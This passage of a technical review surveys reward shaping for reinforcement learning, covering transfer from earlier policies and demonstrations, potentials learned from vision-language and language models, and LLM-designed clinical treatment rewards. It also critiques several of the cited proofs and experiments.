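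Choosing the right source task can also prevent harm from transfer. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) tested this on FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice. The transition probabilities of two source tasks differed from the target task's by only 0.01 and 0.02 in total variation distance, while those of a third differed by 0.3. The paper compared averaging over the sources with relying on the most informative one, and the second method avoided negative transfer. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) also selects among source tasks, choosing a subset during Q-learning to suit the target task.

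A wider range of source tasks may also help. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) trained a program to correct the actions of a pretrained robot policy. With one training method and two source tasks, the success rate on those tasks rose from 18% to 87%, but on 18 other tasks it fell from 23% to about 5%. Training on 16 and then 112 tasks reduced the harm. These corrections change the policy directly, without the guarantee of policy invariance, so a potential learned from two tasks might do less damage.

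*Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for reusing trained models, finds that similarity between source and target is the clearest condition for success. Its evidence does not support a general claim that transfer helps. Some transfers make no difference, which *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) calls neutral. Its robot arms reused the first layer of a network from another task, which can fail to help when the objects or rewards differ too much. Most of this recent evidence concerns policies, network weights or learning targets. For learned potentials, the 2012 experiment with the misplaced beacon is still one of the few that varied the mismatch step by step and measured the delay.

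## Transferring a finished policy from an easier task

A designer can turn an earlier agent's values into a potential only if those values are available. Sometimes only the agent's finished policy is available, for instance because the agent used an algorithm that doesn't estimate values, or because it was a person. *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) assumes access to only this policy. In the new task, the agent earns extra reward for actions the old policy would have taken.

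### From a policy to a reward

The two tasks may have different states and actions, so the agent needs an inter-task mapping. This consists of a function χ_S, which assigns a source state to every target state, and a function χ_A, which does the same for actions. If π(s, a) is the probability that the old policy takes action a in state s, the agent's reward for following it is

R_π(s, a) = π(χ_S(s), χ_A(a)).

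The old policies in the experiments always took the same action in a given state, so with a single mapping the reward was 1 for a matching action and 0 for any other.

Brys and colleagues used the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues instead of adding this reward directly. In that method, the agent learns a potential from the negated advice during training. They set the learning rate for the potential to 2.5 to 10 times the rate for the Q-values so that the advice would take effect early.

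They also tried using π(χ_S(s), χ_A(a)) as a fixed potential. It did worse, and they left the results out of the paper. They attribute the worse performance to the way steady advice cancels out in a fixed potential. But they do not say whether the agent added the potential back when choosing actions, so it is hard to judge how fair the comparison was.

### One old policy, two directions

In the standard Mountain Car task, the car moves along a line. Its state is its position and velocity, and it can push left, push right or coast. In the three-dimensional version, the car moves over a surface. Its state is its position and velocity along each of two axes, and it can push west, east, south or north, or coast.

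The actions west and south correspond to left, and east and north to right. The state mapping is ambiguous, because the old policy can take either the east–west position and velocity or the north–south ones as its input. Brys and colleagues use both and average the two rewards.

Suppose the old policy would push right given the east–west values and left given the north–south values, so the sensible pushes are east and south. A push in any direction matches the old policy for only one of the two inputs and earns 0.5, so the average here only rewards the car for pushing instead of coasting. When the policy would push right for both inputs, east and north each earn 1. An expert could have kept more of the information by judging east and west only by the east–west values, and north and south only by the north–south values.

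### Following the old policy directly

Brys and colleagues compared shaping with probabilistic policy reuse, which Fernández and Veloso introduced in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006). This method does not change the reward. With probability ψ, the agent takes the old policy's action, and otherwise it chooses as usual.

Fernández and Veloso tested policy reuse on a grid of rooms where only the goal's position changed between tasks. When the old policy led to a goal in the same room as the new goal, the agent's average discounted reward per episode exceeded 0.15 within 100 episodes. With policies for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, and the agent learned more slowly than without reuse.

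Brys and colleagues started ψ at 1 and multiplied it by 0.99 after every episode, or by 0.95 in the Mario task. After about 69 episodes, or 14 in Mario, the agent still used the old policy for half of its actions. In three-dimensional Mountain Car, the agent chose at random between the two inputs, and then at random between the two directions matching the old action. In the example above, it would push in all four directions equally often.

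### Three experiments

They ran 100 trials of each experiment and retrained the source policy for every trial. To see how much its quality mattered, they transferred it once after little training and once after more:

- **Mountain Car:** The agent learned the two-dimensional task for 25 or 100 episodes. It needed about 50 to converge.
- **Cart Pole:** The pole's weight rose from 0.1 to 1.0, which made the task much harder. The states and actions stayed the same, so no mapping was necessary. The agent had not found the optimal policy after either 25 or 100 episodes of the easier task.
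- **Mario:** In this version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent collects points for coins and for finishing the level, and loses points when it gets hurt. It first learned a level without enemies for 10 or 100 episodes, using 16 states. The same level with enemies had 7,072 states, because the agent also observed the position of the nearest enemy. The mapping ignored this information.

| Target task | Source episodes | Shaping | Policy reuse |
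|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 25 | Faster than no transfer | Worse than no transfer |
| Mountain Car | 100 | Faster than no transfer | Large initial jump, then a drop before recovery |
| Cart Pole | 25 | Much better than policy reuse | Initial jump, smaller benefit |
| Cart Pole | 100 | Caught up with policy reuse after about 600 episodes | Initial jump that lasted |
| Mario | 10 | Faster than no transfer | About the same as shaping |
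| Mario | 100 | Best final policies | Much larger initial jump |

Shaping did better than no transfer in all six cases, even with a poor source policy. Brys and colleagues suggest this is because the shaped agent always combines the advice with the new task's rewards, whereas policy reuse switches between old and new knowledge.

Shaping did not produce an immediate jump in performance, because the agent has to experience some transitions before the advice affects its Q-values. Brys and colleagues tried to speed this up by writing the fixed potential into the initial Q-table, but the improvement was modest. With the better source policy in Cart Pole, the slow start left shaping behind policy reuse for more than half of the 1,000 episodes.

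The drop in Mountain Car has a different cause. All Q-values started at −250, every step gave a reward of −1, and γ was 1. Following the old policy therefore lowered the values of the actions it recommended, except near the goal, and the agent avoided those actions once it began to choose for itself. In Cart Pole, Brys and colleagues prevented a similar drop by starting the Q-values at −1 instead of 0 when they used policy reuse. They say the step reward of 0 then raises the value of every action the agent takes. This explanation seems incomplete, because with γ = 1, a reward of 0 leaves a value of −1 unchanged if the next value is also −1.

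Shaping and policy reuse can also work together, because shaping changes the reward and policy reuse changes how the agent selects actions. The combination always matched or beat policy reuse alone. It was the best choice overall in Cart Pole, but in Mario, after 100 source episodes, shaping alone led to better final policies.

The poor source policies came from agents that had stopped learning too early on a closely related task. None of the source policies was deliberately misleading, so the experiments don't show how well shaping would work with a policy for the wrong goal.

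### What remains of the guarantee

Brys and colleagues considered convergence an advantage of their method because they believed that shaping preserved the usual guarantees automatically, whereas policy reuse has to reduce ψ to preserve them. Five years later, Behboudian and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, showed that the underlying method is not policy-invariant. They did not discuss policy transfer, but the flaw appears to apply to it too, since a transferred policy is another source of advice.

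In Mountain Car, this could make the agent prefer a slower route to the goal. Once the potential has settled, a step that fully matches the old policy earns a shaping reward of 1, which cancels the step's cost of 1. Suppose one route takes 160 steps, all of which match the old policy, and another takes 100 steps, of which 20 don't match and earn no shaping reward. The base returns are −160 and −100, so the second route is better. With shaping, the returns become 0 and −20, so the agent prefers the first route because it is now minimizing departures from the old policy instead of the time to the goal.

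It is unclear whether this happened in the experiments, because Brys and colleagues compared the methods with one another and not with an optimal policy. The measured speed-ups are still valid, since they do not depend on the proof. But the theoretical comparison is reversed, because policy reuse is guaranteed to converge if ψ falls to 0 and this kind of shaping has no such guarantee. Using R_π as the fading advice in PIES could repair this, although the designer would then have to choose a schedule, as with ψ.

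### Who supplies the mapping

Brys and colleagues wrote their mappings by hand. Fachantidis, Partalas and colleagues (2011) say in *Transfer Learning via Multiple Inter-Task Mappings* that this is typical and requires a domain expert. The expert no longer has to say which states or actions are good, but still has to say which ones correspond between the two tasks.

A wrong mapping can turn a good policy into bad advice. If the mapping swapped left and right in Mountain Car, the agent would earn a reward for braking whenever it should accelerate. This would only slow learning if the potential were fixed and the agent added it back correctly, but with the learned potential, the agent might never recover.

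*Autonomous Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Kuhlmann and Stone, 2008) measured the effect of the mapping in the same pair of Mountain Car tasks, but transferred Q-values instead of a policy. When they averaged over all possible mappings, the agent learned much more slowly than without transfer. Averaging helped Brys and colleagues because an expert had already narrowed the choice to two reasonable mappings.

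Their program, MASTER, finds a mapping in four steps:

1. The agent learns the two-dimensional task and records its transitions.
2. It takes random actions in the three-dimensional task for a few episodes.
3. Neural networks learn from these episodes to predict the effect of each action.
4. The program translates the old transitions with each of 240 candidate mappings and checks how well the networks predict the results.

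The best way of matching the state variables paired positions with positions and velocities with velocities, and its average error was less than half that of any alternative. The actions were harder to match, because a push in the old task changes the only velocity, while a push in the new task changes just one of two. Taylor and colleagues therefore gave each pair of actions a weight inversely proportional to its error. By their figures, a push west in the new task would still take about 26% of its transferred value from a push right in the old one, even though the two are opposites.

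Even so, agents with the learned mapping did significantly better from episode 2 to episode 473 than agents without transfer, and almost as well as agents with a handwritten mapping. The benefit remained when the researchers counted the episodes spent on the source task and on collecting data.

MASTER compares the tasks' state transitions but not their rewards. If the goal were in the opposite corner, the same mapping would look just as good, but Taylor and colleagues expected that transfer would not help and might do harm.

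The best mapping can also differ between parts of a task. Fachantidis and colleagues divided three-dimensional Mountain Car into regions and had a program choose a mapping for each, based on how well the translated transitions fitted the new ones. In one run, about 88% of its choices paired positions with positions and velocities with velocities. Agents that used several mappings at once without selecting among them performed poorly.

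Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, use the target task's rewards to learn a mapping. Their algorithm, QAvatar, looks for the mapping under which the old Q-values come closest to satisfying the target task's Bellman equation. It then combines the old Q-values with those it is learning, giving more weight to whichever have the smaller error. In five simulated robot tasks, it reached a set level of performance in 44% to 73% of the steps that the same type of learner needed without transfer.

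In one test, a four-legged robot that had learned to run forward had to run backward. Because the robot's body is symmetrical, QAvatar could learn a mapping that swapped front and back, which made the old Q-values useful. When the researchers instead mapped every state and action to itself, the old Q-values favoured the wrong direction, and QAvatar gave them little weight. Brys and colleagues' method has no such check, so the agent receives the same advice however badly it fits. However, QAvatar takes about twice as long to train and transfers Q-values directly instead of using them as a potential.

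### Potentials from demonstrations

An expert who can perform the new task doesn't need a source task or a mapping between tasks. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, build a potential from recorded states and actions. The potential of action a in state s is high if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state:

Φ(s, a) = max exp( −d² / 2σ ),

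where d is the distance between s and a demonstrated state, and the maximum runs over all recorded states in which the demonstrator took action a. The researchers first rescale every state variable to lie between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.2, a distance of 0.1 gives a potential of 0.98, and a distance of 0.5 gives 0.54. If the demonstrator never took an action, its potential is 0 everywhere.

In Cart Pole, a 128-step demonstration greatly sped up learning. The comparison method, HAT, trains a decision tree to imitate the demonstrator and uses it to set the initial Q-values. Shaping needed far shorter demonstrations than HAT, but HAT did better with the longest ones, of up to 4,096 steps. The demonstrator made 5% of its moves at random, and the decision tree smoothed out these mistakes, whereas shaping used each of them as advice.

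In Mario, the agent saw a single run by one of four demonstrators. Their average scores ranged from 962 points for a poorly trained agent to 2,619 for a nearly optimal one. The human demonstrator averaged 1,924 points but acted inconsistently. Shaping matched or beat the other methods with each demonstrator.

The Mario experiment is only loosely "shaping", because Brys and colleagues used the potential just to set the initial Q-values. Adding the shaping reward as well made the results worse. In Cart Pole, they used the potential both to set the initial Q-values and to shape the reward. The agent would again have to add Φ back when it chooses an action, but they do not describe this step. They acknowledge that a designer has to tune σ, scale the potential and decide how to use it.

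*Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) builds on this idea, which it describes as a way to avoid unstable early training. The paper applies reward shaping to a search for formulas that predict financial returns.

*Beyond Pixels* uses five demonstrations to learn a potential for a robot arm. The method tracks points on the gripper and the objects and describes their movements relative to one another, because comparing camera images directly would make the potential depend on the viewpoint and the appearance of the objects. A language model writes a short program that calculates progress from these movements, and an optimizer adjusts the program's numerical settings to fit the demonstrations. The same program worked without retraining for new positions, camera angles and objects.

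Because PBRS gives failed episodes almost the same return, a robot that drops an object at the last moment gets no credit for lifting it. The paper therefore adds milestones that preserve credit for partial progress, and offers a proof that the optimal policy stays the same. Unlike ordinary PBRS, the milestones seem to change the ranking of the other policies, because two policies that both fail can then have different returns.

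## Potentials learned from a vision language model

A potential built from demonstrations requires someone who can perform the task. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), Müller and Kudenko replace this person with a vision language model, a general-purpose program that takes images and text and answers in text. A person only writes a sentence about the goal, such as "Open a drawer." The model compares pairs of camera images from the agent's own attempts, and a much smaller network turns its answers into a potential.

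### From pairs of images to a potential

For each pair, the model is prompted to describe what the two images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then outputs 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.

The smaller network, called the preference model, gives every image a score r. It predicts the probability that image i is better than image j as

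P(i better than j) = exp(r_i) / ( exp(r_i) + exp(r_j) ),

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the answers. Since scores can be any size, a sigmoid function squashes them to between 0 and 1. The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 / ( 1 + exp(−r(s)) ),

with Φ = 0 in terminal states. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, in line with the bounds on scale from their 2025 paper.

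Suppose two images have scores of −0.5 and 0.5. The preference model then predicts a 73% probability that the second is better. Their potentials are 0.34 and 0.56, so with γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for a step from the first state to the second is about 0.21.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance, and the program stores its transitions and images.
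2. The program draws 20 random pairs of stored images, and the vision language model labels them.
3. The preference model trains on the labels collected so far.
4. The program recomputes the shaping reward of every stored transition with the new potential.
5. The agent learns and collects new experience for 4,000 steps, and the program returns to step 2.

Over a million steps, this adds up to about 5,000 comparisons.

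The fourth step is necessary because the agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored transitions many times. Without this step, old transitions would keep rewards from outdated potentials. The program recomputes both terms of each shaping reward with the same potential, which avoids the mismatch that Bahrpeyma warns about. But the agent's value estimates still reflect the previous potential until further training updates them. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that changing the potential so often may hinder convergence.

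### Seven robot tasks

They tested the method on two sets of simulated tasks. In Meta-World, a robot arm manipulates a single object on a table. In Franka Kitchen, an arm works in a kitchen full of other objects. The agent earns 1 for each step in which the target object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Every episode runs until its time limit of 500 or 280 steps, so an agent that keeps the object in place soon earns far more than the largest possible potential. The exact scale of the potential therefore probably matters less here than in a task that ends at the goal.

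Müller and Kudenko used two vision language models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion for the kitchen. They chose the smallest versions that reliably answered in the required format. Both ran on a single graphics card.

The potential was compared with the sparse reward alone and with a hand-designed dense reward based on the exact distances between gripper, object and goal. A third baseline was RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward, with the sparse reward added. Each setting was run five times, and the runs were compared by discounted sparse reward.

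| Task | Correct labels | Learned signal as potential | Learned signal as direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 59.4% | Faster than the human-designed reward | Hindered learning |
| Window-open | 54.7% | Better than sparse | Similar to the potential |
| Drawer-open | 47.7% | Slightly better than sparse | Could fall below sparse |
| Door-open | 48.5% | Slightly better than sparse | Could fall below sparse |
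| Microwave | 75.3% | Better than sparse | Similar to the potential |
| Top-burner | 70.2% | Better than sparse | Hindered learning |
| Light-switch | 60.4% | Better than sparse | Hindered learning |

With the sparse reward, an agent either reached the goal by chance and then learned quickly, or never received any reward. With the potential, all runs on button-press and window-open approached the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. Learning the kitchen tasks took longer and was less reliable, although the labels were more accurate. The kitchen robot has more joints to control, so knowing which state is better may help less when that state is hard to reach.

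The human-designed reward does worse on button-press partly because it is not potential-based and, as Müller and Kudenko note, can lead to suboptimal policies.

Different memory sizes also complicate the comparison with the sparse and dense rewards. Agents with those rewards stored up to a million transitions, while agents with either learned signal stored 200,000, which could have affected how fast they learned. The comparison between the potential and the direct reward is better controlled, because both used the same memory size and kind of labels.

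### The bias towards the second image

To measure accuracy, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from successful runs and had the model compare every pair in both orders. An image counted as better if the object was closer to its goal position or, when the object was equally far from the goal in both, if the gripper was closer to the object. The labels for drawer-open and door-open were no better than chance, since always choosing the second image would give an accuracy of 49.5%. They suspect that the bright green drawer and the black door with its unusual handle looked unlike anything in the model's training data. Accuracy may have differed while the agent was training, since an untrained agent produces few images of a nearly finished task.

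Ovis2 chose the second image in 81% to 94% of the Meta-World comparisons. The reported figures for button-press imply that it chose the second image about 91% of the time when that image was better and about 71% of the time when it was worse. Its answers were informative only because these rates differed by 20 percentage points.

The program presents each pair in random order, so the bias does not favour any particular image, but it still flattens the potential. If the better of two images wins 90% of the comparisons, their scores differ by 2.2, and their potentials can differ by up to 0.45. If it wins only 59.4%, the scores differ by 0.38 and the potentials by at most 0.085.

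Müller and Kudenko argue that this is harmless because only the order of the shaping rewards matters. But a flat potential can give good steps a negative reward. Suppose the potential rises by 0.085 over a successful run of 50 steps, from about 0.41 to 0.49. Each step raises it by 0.0017, but discounting subtracts more than 0.004. Standing still earns slightly less, so the order is correct, but the difference is small for a neural network to learn from.

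The researchers also tried a training objective meant to be more robust to wrong labels, but it made no difference. Reducing the number of labels per batch from 20 to 5 gave the worst results in all four Meta-World tasks. Batches of 10, 20 and 40 labels worked about equally well.

### Deliberately wrong labels

In another test on door-open, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision language model with a program that knew the true distances and flipped a fixed share of its labels at random. They trained 20 agents for each level of accuracy. Agents learned faster with more accurate labels, and the improvement was visible from 60% accuracy upwards. Even with every label wrong, the agents learned to earn the sparse reward.

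The paper reports that runs with mostly wrong labels tend to do worse than unshaped runs in the initial stages, but also that all shaped runs outperform the unshaped ones. These statements are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if those runs start more slowly and overtake the unshaped ones later. The paper does not say that this happened.

It is also surprising that a potential pointing away from the goal helps at all. Müller and Kudenko suggest that it may still make exploration more efficient. Devlin's random potentials had a similar effect in the coordination game. The different memory sizes could also be the cause, and an unshaped agent with the smaller memory would have been a useful control.

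### What people still supply

The method replaces the formula for the potential, but people still make several decisions:

- They write the goal sentence. For two of the kitchen tasks, Müller and Kudenko had to change the original wording to say where the light switch was and which burner to turn on.
- They choose a camera view that shows the relevant objects. In Meta-World, the researchers also removed coloured markers from the images in case they distracted the model.
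- They set the scale of the potential.
- They define the sparse reward, which requires some way of detecting success.

The researchers also wrote a longer prompt for the kitchen tasks, telling the model to judge the state of the target object first and to consider the gripper's distance only if the object is in the same state in both images. The same rule defines a correct label in the accuracy test, so the prompt may partly explain the higher accuracy in the kitchen. The researchers also changed the model between the two sets of tasks, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

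### Potentials written by language models

A language model without vision needs a description of the situation in words. In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) let an agent explore without a goal and turned its experience into captions. They then asked a language model what generally seemed useful in that environment. Because they didn't tell it the later task, they could use the same potential for many tasks.

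They compared three ways of obtaining the potential. In the first, the model wrote a program to calculate the potential and revised it over 20 rounds. In the second, the model compared pairs of five-step episodes, and a neural network learned scores from these comparisons, much as in the vision-based method. In the third, the model suggested goals, and the potential measured how similar the agent's recent history was to the closest suggestion.

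In large MiniGrid maps, all three generally led to faster learning than several exploration methods, even when the target was a colour or type of object that was missing from the earlier experience. The written programs were less stable than the other two and depended most on the quality of the model. A small open model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, couldn't write a working program, but its comparisons and suggested goals were only slightly less useful than GPT-4's. Zhang and colleagues could not use written programs in Crafter, a survival game that the agent sees as images, because code can't easily interpret raw images. The other two approaches helped with most tasks in Crafter.

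Someone has to write the software that produces the captions, and this work is easy to overlook. The first two approaches need captions only for the earlier experience, but the suggested goals require them throughout training.

Other methods use the model for different parts of the potential. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assigns potentials to the steps of a plan generated by a language model. In *Reward-Zero* (2026), the potential is the similarity between a caption of the current state and a description of the goal. In *LLM-ALSO* (2026), language models choose only the weights of a few handwritten components for a team of foraging agents. This limits the damage from a bad answer, but the paper does not assume policy invariance, because its potential may also depend on information stored during training.

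Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model divide a task into subgoals and rate the agent's progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. They use this rating as the potential and offer a proof that the best policy stays the same however wrong the ratings are. But the proof overlooks what happens when the subgoal changes. Their formula is

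F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g),

where g is the subgoal at the start of the step. When the agent completes a subgoal, it receives a reward for reaching a rating of 1. The next shaping reward starts from the rating for the new subgoal, which may be 0. The agent therefore never gives back what it gained, and a bad plan can reward it for completing useless subgoals. Using the new subgoal in the first term would restore the cancellation.

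Their numerical check did not reveal this problem because it used a task with three states and no subgoals. They also switched the shaping off in their only training experiment because rating every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The work therefore provides no evidence on whether such ratings speed up learning.

More recent models seem good at judging progress from text. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on household and science tasks played through text. Given two partly completed attempts, the models picked the more advanced one in 80% to 98% of cases. These figures are much higher than those for the robot images, perhaps because a text history lists what the agent has already done, which a single image may not show.

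To turn these judgments into a potential, Zhao and colleagues built a list of milestones for each task from its description and one successful expert run. A language model then estimated which milestone the agent had reached. Training with this signal gave success rates 3 to 8 percentage points higher than training only on the final outcome, with all three agent models and in both environments.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave up policy invariance. They used γ in the shaping formula but a smaller discount factor to add up the rewards, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. An attempt that fails late can therefore earn more than one that fails immediately. The agents they compared also differed in how they assigned credit. Those that learned only from outcomes gave every action in an episode the same credit, while the others judged each step separately. The experiment therefore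 can't show how much of the improvement came from the language model's judgments.

### When the model writes the reward itself

A language model can also write extra rewards that are not potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this goes wrong. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a task description and wrote a reward function in Python, and a PPO agent trained with it.

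For a MiniGrid task in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door, one of these functions gave 0.02 for every forward move. The agent walked in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving forward forever has a discounted return of 2, while MiniGrid's reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. This is the same mistake as in the bicycle experiment. In other cases, the model confused the action numbers or used information that the environment did not provide.

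These are the average success rates over ten runs, where the refined version let the model revise its function up to three times after short test runs:

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | Refined | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava line | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
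| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The extra rewards helped most in tasks with clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. In the two tasks that mainly required navigating the map, agents without shaping did best. Handwritten rewards did not help there either, so the problem was not specific to the language model.

On the key-and-door task, the first reward functions varied greatly in how well they worked. Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds, and estimated that the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variation in success. Someone who asks for a single reward function may therefore get one that solves the task or one that is useless.

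Better instructions and stronger models reduced these problems. With a complete description of the interface, none of the accepted functions used undocumented information or invalid actions. On the key-and-door task, the average success rate of first attempts was 79% with Haiku 4.5, 91% with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Further refinement often raised the averages, but none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

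Wang and colleagues did not test the same ideas in the form of potentials. Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to walk in circles but would not have corrected a misunderstanding of the interface.

### The agent's own estimates as a potential

The last approach uses no outside knowledge. Since the ideal potential is V*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate of V* instead, multiplied by a constant η:

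Φ(s) = ηV(s).

The potential changes whenever the estimate does. If learning converges, the potential settles at η/(1 + η) times the true V* (half of V* when η = 1), and the best action in each state stays the same.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the values converge for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In their Atari experiments, they used η from 0.5 to 10, at least a hundred times the limit. The proof therefore does not cover these experiments, although learning worked in many of them.

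They trained deep Q-networks on 40 games, with five runs for each value of η. With the best value for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five. In six games, even the best value made the results worse. Choosing the value this way makes the method look better than it would with a value fixed in advance, since the best of six settings will often beat the baseline by chance. Across all games, a value of about 2 worked best, and higher values eventually reduced performance. The method also improved learning in Pendulum, a control task with continuous actions, over a wide range of η.

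Part of the benefit may come from larger learning steps. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that, for a simple algorithm that learns only state values, this shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. With η = 2, the learning rate triples and the rewards shrink to a third of their size. The deep Q-networks learn in a more complicated way, so the equivalence does not fully explain their results.

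Before the agent has earned any reward, its own estimates contain no information about the goal, unlike those of a vision language model. In the robot tasks, many agents trained with the sparse reward never reached the goal. If their own estimates had served as the potential and had started near zero, the shaping rewards would have stayed near zero.

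## Clinical treatment, web agents and theorem proving without the guarantee

Policy invariance preserves the behaviour that the base reward favours, so if that behaviour is wrong, an exact potential can only help the agent find it sooner. A designer who gives up invariance can use the extra reward to correct the base reward, but the agent may then collect the extra reward instead of doing the task, as the bicycle agent did. Three projects from 2026 knowingly take this risk.

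### Why survival may be the wrong reward

In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) present medR, a method for designing rewards for programs that learn to treat intensive-care patients. Such a program can't experiment on patients, so it learns from hospital records of what clinicians did and what happened next. A common base reward is +100 if the patient leaves intensive care alive and −100 if the patient dies. Xu and colleagues note that invariance assumes this reward "already defines the ideal behavior", but argue that the reward does not.

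One of their reasons is that survival depends partly on chance, since a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite excellent care. Another is that survival doesn't capture everything that matters, since a policy could keep patients alive with aggressive treatment that does lasting harm. Only the second reason is an argument against invariance. Chance makes learning slow and unreliable, but its effects average out over enough patients, and an exact potential can help in the meantime. More patients don't make up for a goal that is missing from the reward. If two policies save equally many patients and one gives needlessly high doses, exact shaping still ranks them equally.

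Xu and colleagues therefore leave survival out of the training reward altogether:

R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a),

where t is the time in hours, C(a) is the cost of the dose and λ is its weight. If the final potential were 0, as exact shaping requires, the potential terms would add up to the same total for every treatment, and the best policy would be to give no treatment at all. medR keeps the final potential, so a stay of T hours has a return of γ^T Φ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0), minus the discounted cost of all doses. The agent has to bring the patient into a good final state quickly and with little treatment.

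### The medical knowledge in the potential

The potential is a weighted sum over six or seven measurements, multiplied by a factor δ(t) that shrinks with time:

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × Σ w × S × U.

S scores how healthy a measurement is, from 0 to 1. In the published example for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, mean blood pressure scores 1 at 75 mmHg and 0.61 at 57 or 93. Lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, scores 1 up to 1.6 and about 0.5 at 3. U is the confidence in the measurement, which falls exponentially as the measurement gets older, to 0.14 after 12 hours in the same example. The factor δ(t) halves every 48 hours to discourage long stays.

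Most of this knowledge comes from a language model. The model receives statistics on each measurement, such as how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment, and selects the most informative measurements. Xu and colleagues repeat the selection several times, keep the measurements selected in a majority of runs, and have clinicians check the choices and the reasons for them. The language model then writes 20 candidate reward functions in Python, including the healthy ranges.

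Some of the published examples contain medical errors. The function for mechanical ventilation always scores lower carbon dioxide in the blood as better. The lowest value in the data, 16.9 mmHg, gets the highest score and a value of 40 gets only 0.52, although a comment in the code gives 35 to 45 as normal. The function for dialysis sets its potassium target at 0.42 on a scale from the lowest to the highest recorded value. That is about 5.2, above the normal range of 3.5 to 5.0 given in the code's comment, and a healthy value of 4.2 scores only 0.07. Such mistakes could only slow learning with exact shaping, but here they change which treatment earns the most reward. The paper describes these functions as samples, so the ones used in training may differ. It doesn't mention clinicians reviewing the finished code.

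The time factor also rewards records that end early, whatever the cause. With the sepsis settings and γ = 0.99, a patient who ends a 72-hour record in perfect health contributes a final potential of 0.17, while one who dies after 30 hours with a health score of 0.4 contributes 0.19. An hour at the highest dose of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, carries a penalty of 0.25, so withholding treatment can also earn more reward than recovery. The learning algorithm for sepsis probably reduces these effects, because it is limited to actions that clinicians often chose in similar situations.

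### What hospital records can show

Xu and colleagues do check whether their rewards fit real outcomes. They calculate each candidate's total reward for recorded stays, measure how well it correlates with survival and stable organ function, with recent measurements, and with health gains achieved at low doses, and choose the candidate that best balances the three. For the chosen rewards, the correlation with survival and stable organ function was between 0.60 and 0.69. Rewarding changes in health seems to matter, since removing the potential difference lowered this correlation from 0.68 to 0.44 for sepsis.

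But these correlations describe stays in which clinicians made the decisions. An agent that maximizes the reward may choose treatments that earn high reward without leading to good health. The records contain few examples of such treatments, so this check could easily miss them.

The researchers trained policies for sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilation (2,168) and dialysis (857), and kept about a tenth of the patients for testing. They estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to stays where the clinicians happened to act as the new policy would. These are the estimates, with higher numbers being better:

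| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on a handwritten health reward | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Trained with medR (GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues report these results as improvements of 77%, 67% and 60% over clinicians. However, medR clearly outperformed the handwritten rewards only for ventilation. For sepsis, its confidence interval overlaps with that of the handwritten health reward. For dialysis, medR scored almost the same as a reward based on survival alone, which Xu and colleagues argue against, and medR's confidence interval ran from −52.7 to −16.5.

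The estimates also don't measure survival. They use a reward function generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so a high score means that a policy trained on one model's reward also performs well under another's. If both models make the same mistake about what good treatment is, the score will not reveal it.

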